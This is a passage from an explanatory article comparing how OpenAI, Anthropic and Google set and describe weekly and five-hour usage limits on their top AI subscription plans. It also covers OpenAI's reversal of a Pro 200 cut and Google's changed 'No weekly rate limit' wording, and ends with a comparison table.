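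New Pro 200 subscribers got the lower allowance immediately. Those subscribed at any point in the week before the announcement could keep the old one through 29 October. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* said the lower allowance reflected "our increasingly efficient models". This is reasonable if a newer model uses less of the allowance for the same task, but it would have to use half as much for subscribers to be no worse off.

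After a month of complaints, OpenAI cancelled the cut. On 29 October, Tibo announced that the company was "doubling all usage limits" on the Pro plans and Business Premium, but told Pro 200 subscribers in the same post that their Work and Codex usage would stay the same. McNeal's *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (2026) quotes the post. 男子ハック's *OpenAI、ChatGPT ProのWorkとCodexの利用枠を2倍に。Pro 200の削減は撤回* (2026) and APPSO's *ChatGPT额度官宣翻倍，但免费重置可能要没了* (2026) explain the apparent contradiction using OpenAI's release notes and help page.

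| Subscriber | Change in Work and Codex usage on 29 October |
|---|---|
| Plus | None |
| Pro 100 | Doubled |
| Pro 200, with the old allowance | None, because OpenAI cancelled the cut |
| Pro 200, with the lower allowance | Doubled, to match the old allowance |
| Pro 500 | Doubled |

For Pro 200, the doubling only restored the plan's September limits. Pro 100 and Pro 500 subscribers got more than before, but only for Work and Codex. Their weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro messages in ordinary chat did not change. APPSO also reported that Plus subscribers asked why OpenAI had left them out again.

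### What a 28-day reset would change

When Anthropic lifted its five-hour limit on 30 October, Tibo replied with a remark about 28 days, which the Chinese press translated in two ways. 智东西 has him suggesting that Anthropic announce a 28-day reset period, and 梦瑶 that it learn from the "28-day reset plan".

Taken literally, a 28-day reset period would replace a weekly allowance with one that lasts four weeks. If the new allowance were four times as large, subscribers would get the same total, and a programmer who does all their coding in one week of the month could use all of it then. But anyone who used everything in the first week would have to wait three weeks for more. If the company kept the allowance at its weekly size, the change would be a 75% cut. OpenAI already has a monthly Codex allowance on its Go plan.

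Tibo was more likely referring to his own 28-day challenge. He had promised to release an improvement to Codex or Work every day from 5 October, or else reset the usage limits, according to 机器之心's *即日起，ChatGPT Pro使用额度翻倍* (2026). The doubling came on day 25 and his reply to Anthropic on day 26. On this reading, he was telling Anthropic to try 28 days of improvements and free resets, not a monthly allowance.

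Resets like these add usage beyond the normal schedule. Codex Resets' *Tibo's 28-day Codex challenge* logged six resets in the first 13 days. A subscriber who started with a full allowance, received all six resets and used up each allowance before the next reset would have had seven weekly allowances in less than two weeks, instead of the usual two. Subscribers who never reached the weekly limit would have gained nothing.

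The joke's timing was a little odd. When Tibo announced the doubling the day before, he had said that OpenAI had graduated from a company that kept resetting limits to one that provides tokens.

### Does OpenAI's 20x cover the whole week?

In the spring, OpenAI's multipliers had the same ambiguity as Anthropic's. In May, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* offered Pro buyers "5x or 20x higher rate limits than Plus" without giving a period in that line. VentureBeat reported estimates of 200–1,000 messages per five hours for the $100 plan. This was ten times the Plus figure, but it included a temporary doubling until 31 May, so the normal multiple was five. These estimates do not cover the weekly limit. "Rate limits" at least described a five-hour cap better than Anthropic's "more usage" did.

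机器之心 reports, citing OpenAI's help page, that Pro 200 includes 20 times as much Work and Codex usage as Plus and has no five-hour limit. OpenAI's page on resets lists only a weekly Codex allowance for the Pro plans. If Pro 200 has no five-hour allowance to compare with Plus's, the 20x figure must refer to weekly usage.

This is a strong inference, but OpenAI has not published the size of either allowance. It also means that Pro 200 gives a discount that Max 20x, despite its name, did not. Pro 200 costs $200 a month for 20 Plus-sized weekly allowances, or $10 each, which is half the price of Plus. The planned cut would have reduced the multiple to ten and raised the price of each allowance to $20, the same as Anthropic charges for each Pro-sized weekly allowance on Ultra.

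None of this shows that Pro 200 offers more than Ultra, because Pro 200's multiplier is based on ChatGPT Plus and Ultra's on Claude Pro, and the allowances of those two base plans may differ. A buyer can only compare Pro 200 with Ultra by trying the same work on both.

OpenAI's multiplier doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of work either. In late November, OpenAI told Codex users by email that it had been undercounting usage from some requests to its GPT-6.2 models. Gupta (2026) reported in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that subscribers would reach their limits sooner after the correction, and that the email gave no figures.

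A larger change was due in December. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, reported that chat, Work and Codex would share one allowance, measured in tokens, on Plus, Pro and Business plans, with quick "Instant" chats exempt. This is closer to how Claude's limits work. OpenAI had not announced the size of the new allowance, so the 20x from October may not apply.

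### Google's "No weekly rate limit"

In Antigravity, Google's coding tool, agents write and test software using Gemini models or Anthropic's Claude. On 5 December 2025, Google (2025) announced that subscribers to its AI Pro and AI Ultra plans would have the highest limits, refreshed every five hours. Free users would have a weekly limit instead.

By 12 March 2026, Google had added a weekly limit to AI Pro. PiunikaWeb (2026) described Pro subscribers whose allowance had suddenly dropped to zero and would not reset for nearly a week, and noted that Google's plans page still listed no weekly cap for Ultra. In *Antigravity IDE*, a thread on Google's developer forum, vbasarsahinli complained of a six-day wait on Pro. Someone replying on Google's behalf said that weekly limits were needed for fairness under heavy demand and that they "do not apply to Google AI Ultra".

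Ultra subscribers soon reported otherwise. *[Ultra] Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?* quoted the plan's promise of a five-hour refresh and "No weekly rate limit", and said that Claude models in Antigravity showed a wait of two days and one hour. That wait would be consistent with a weekly limit reached about five days into the week. The user asked Google to correct the description or admit to a bug.

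By 28 March, Google had changed the description to "Highest weekly rate limits", according to a reply in that thread. The new wording confirmed that Ultra had a weekly limit, but nobody from Google answered the question there. In *Antigravity on ULTRA sub*, Glare_Sonor described using up the Claude allowance in 15 minutes and then facing a two-day wait. A reply said that Google had passed the feedback to an internal team, but Glare_Sonor said they had been told exactly the same thing more than ten days earlier.

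In April, *AI Ultra advertises a 5-hour quota reset with no weekly cap* still questioned whether the limit existed. Its author wrote that Claude Code showed both session and weekly usage, while Antigravity showed only one number. The author also suspected that failed requests were using up the allowance, so part of the problem may have been a software fault.

Google's claim was easier to disprove than Anthropic's "20x more usage", because a weekly limit plainly contradicts "No weekly rate limit". But Google corrected its wording within weeks of the complaints, much faster than Anthropic did.

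Some Google Ultra subscribers left anyway. In *Google just stealth-capped Ultra with a weekly limit*, one said they had asked for a refund and were switching to Claude because Anthropic was at least upfront about its business.

Google has kept its weekly limit. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Quota*, a guide checked against Google's documentation on 30 October 2026, says that quotas on both paid plans refresh every five hours until the subscriber reaches a weekly limit, and that Google's Ultra plan has the highest weekly limit.

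### The top plans compared

The table uses the companies' own pages where possible. The OpenAI multiplier comes from 机器之心's report of its help page, Google's current limits come from Agentpedia, and Google's price comes from subscribers' forum posts. The table includes both OpenAI plans because Pro 200 costs the same as Ultra and Pro 500 is OpenAI's largest plan.

| Plan | Monthly price | Five-hour limit | Longer limit | What the multiplier refers to | Date of information |
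|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Ultra | $200 | None for verified accounts | Weekly | Weekly usage, 10x Claude Pro | 25 November 2026 |
| OpenAI Pro 200 | $200 | None for Work and Codex | Weekly | Work and Codex usage, 20x ChatGPT Plus | Limits: 24 October 2026; price and multiplier: 30 October 2026 |
| OpenAI Pro 500 | $500 | None for Work and Codex | Weekly | No multiplier given, only "highest included usage" | Limits: 24 October 2026; price: 30 October 2026; description: early October 2026 |
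| Google AI Ultra | About $250 | Refreshes every five hours | Weekly | No multiplier given, only "highest" weekly limits | Limits: 30 October 2026; price: early 2026 |
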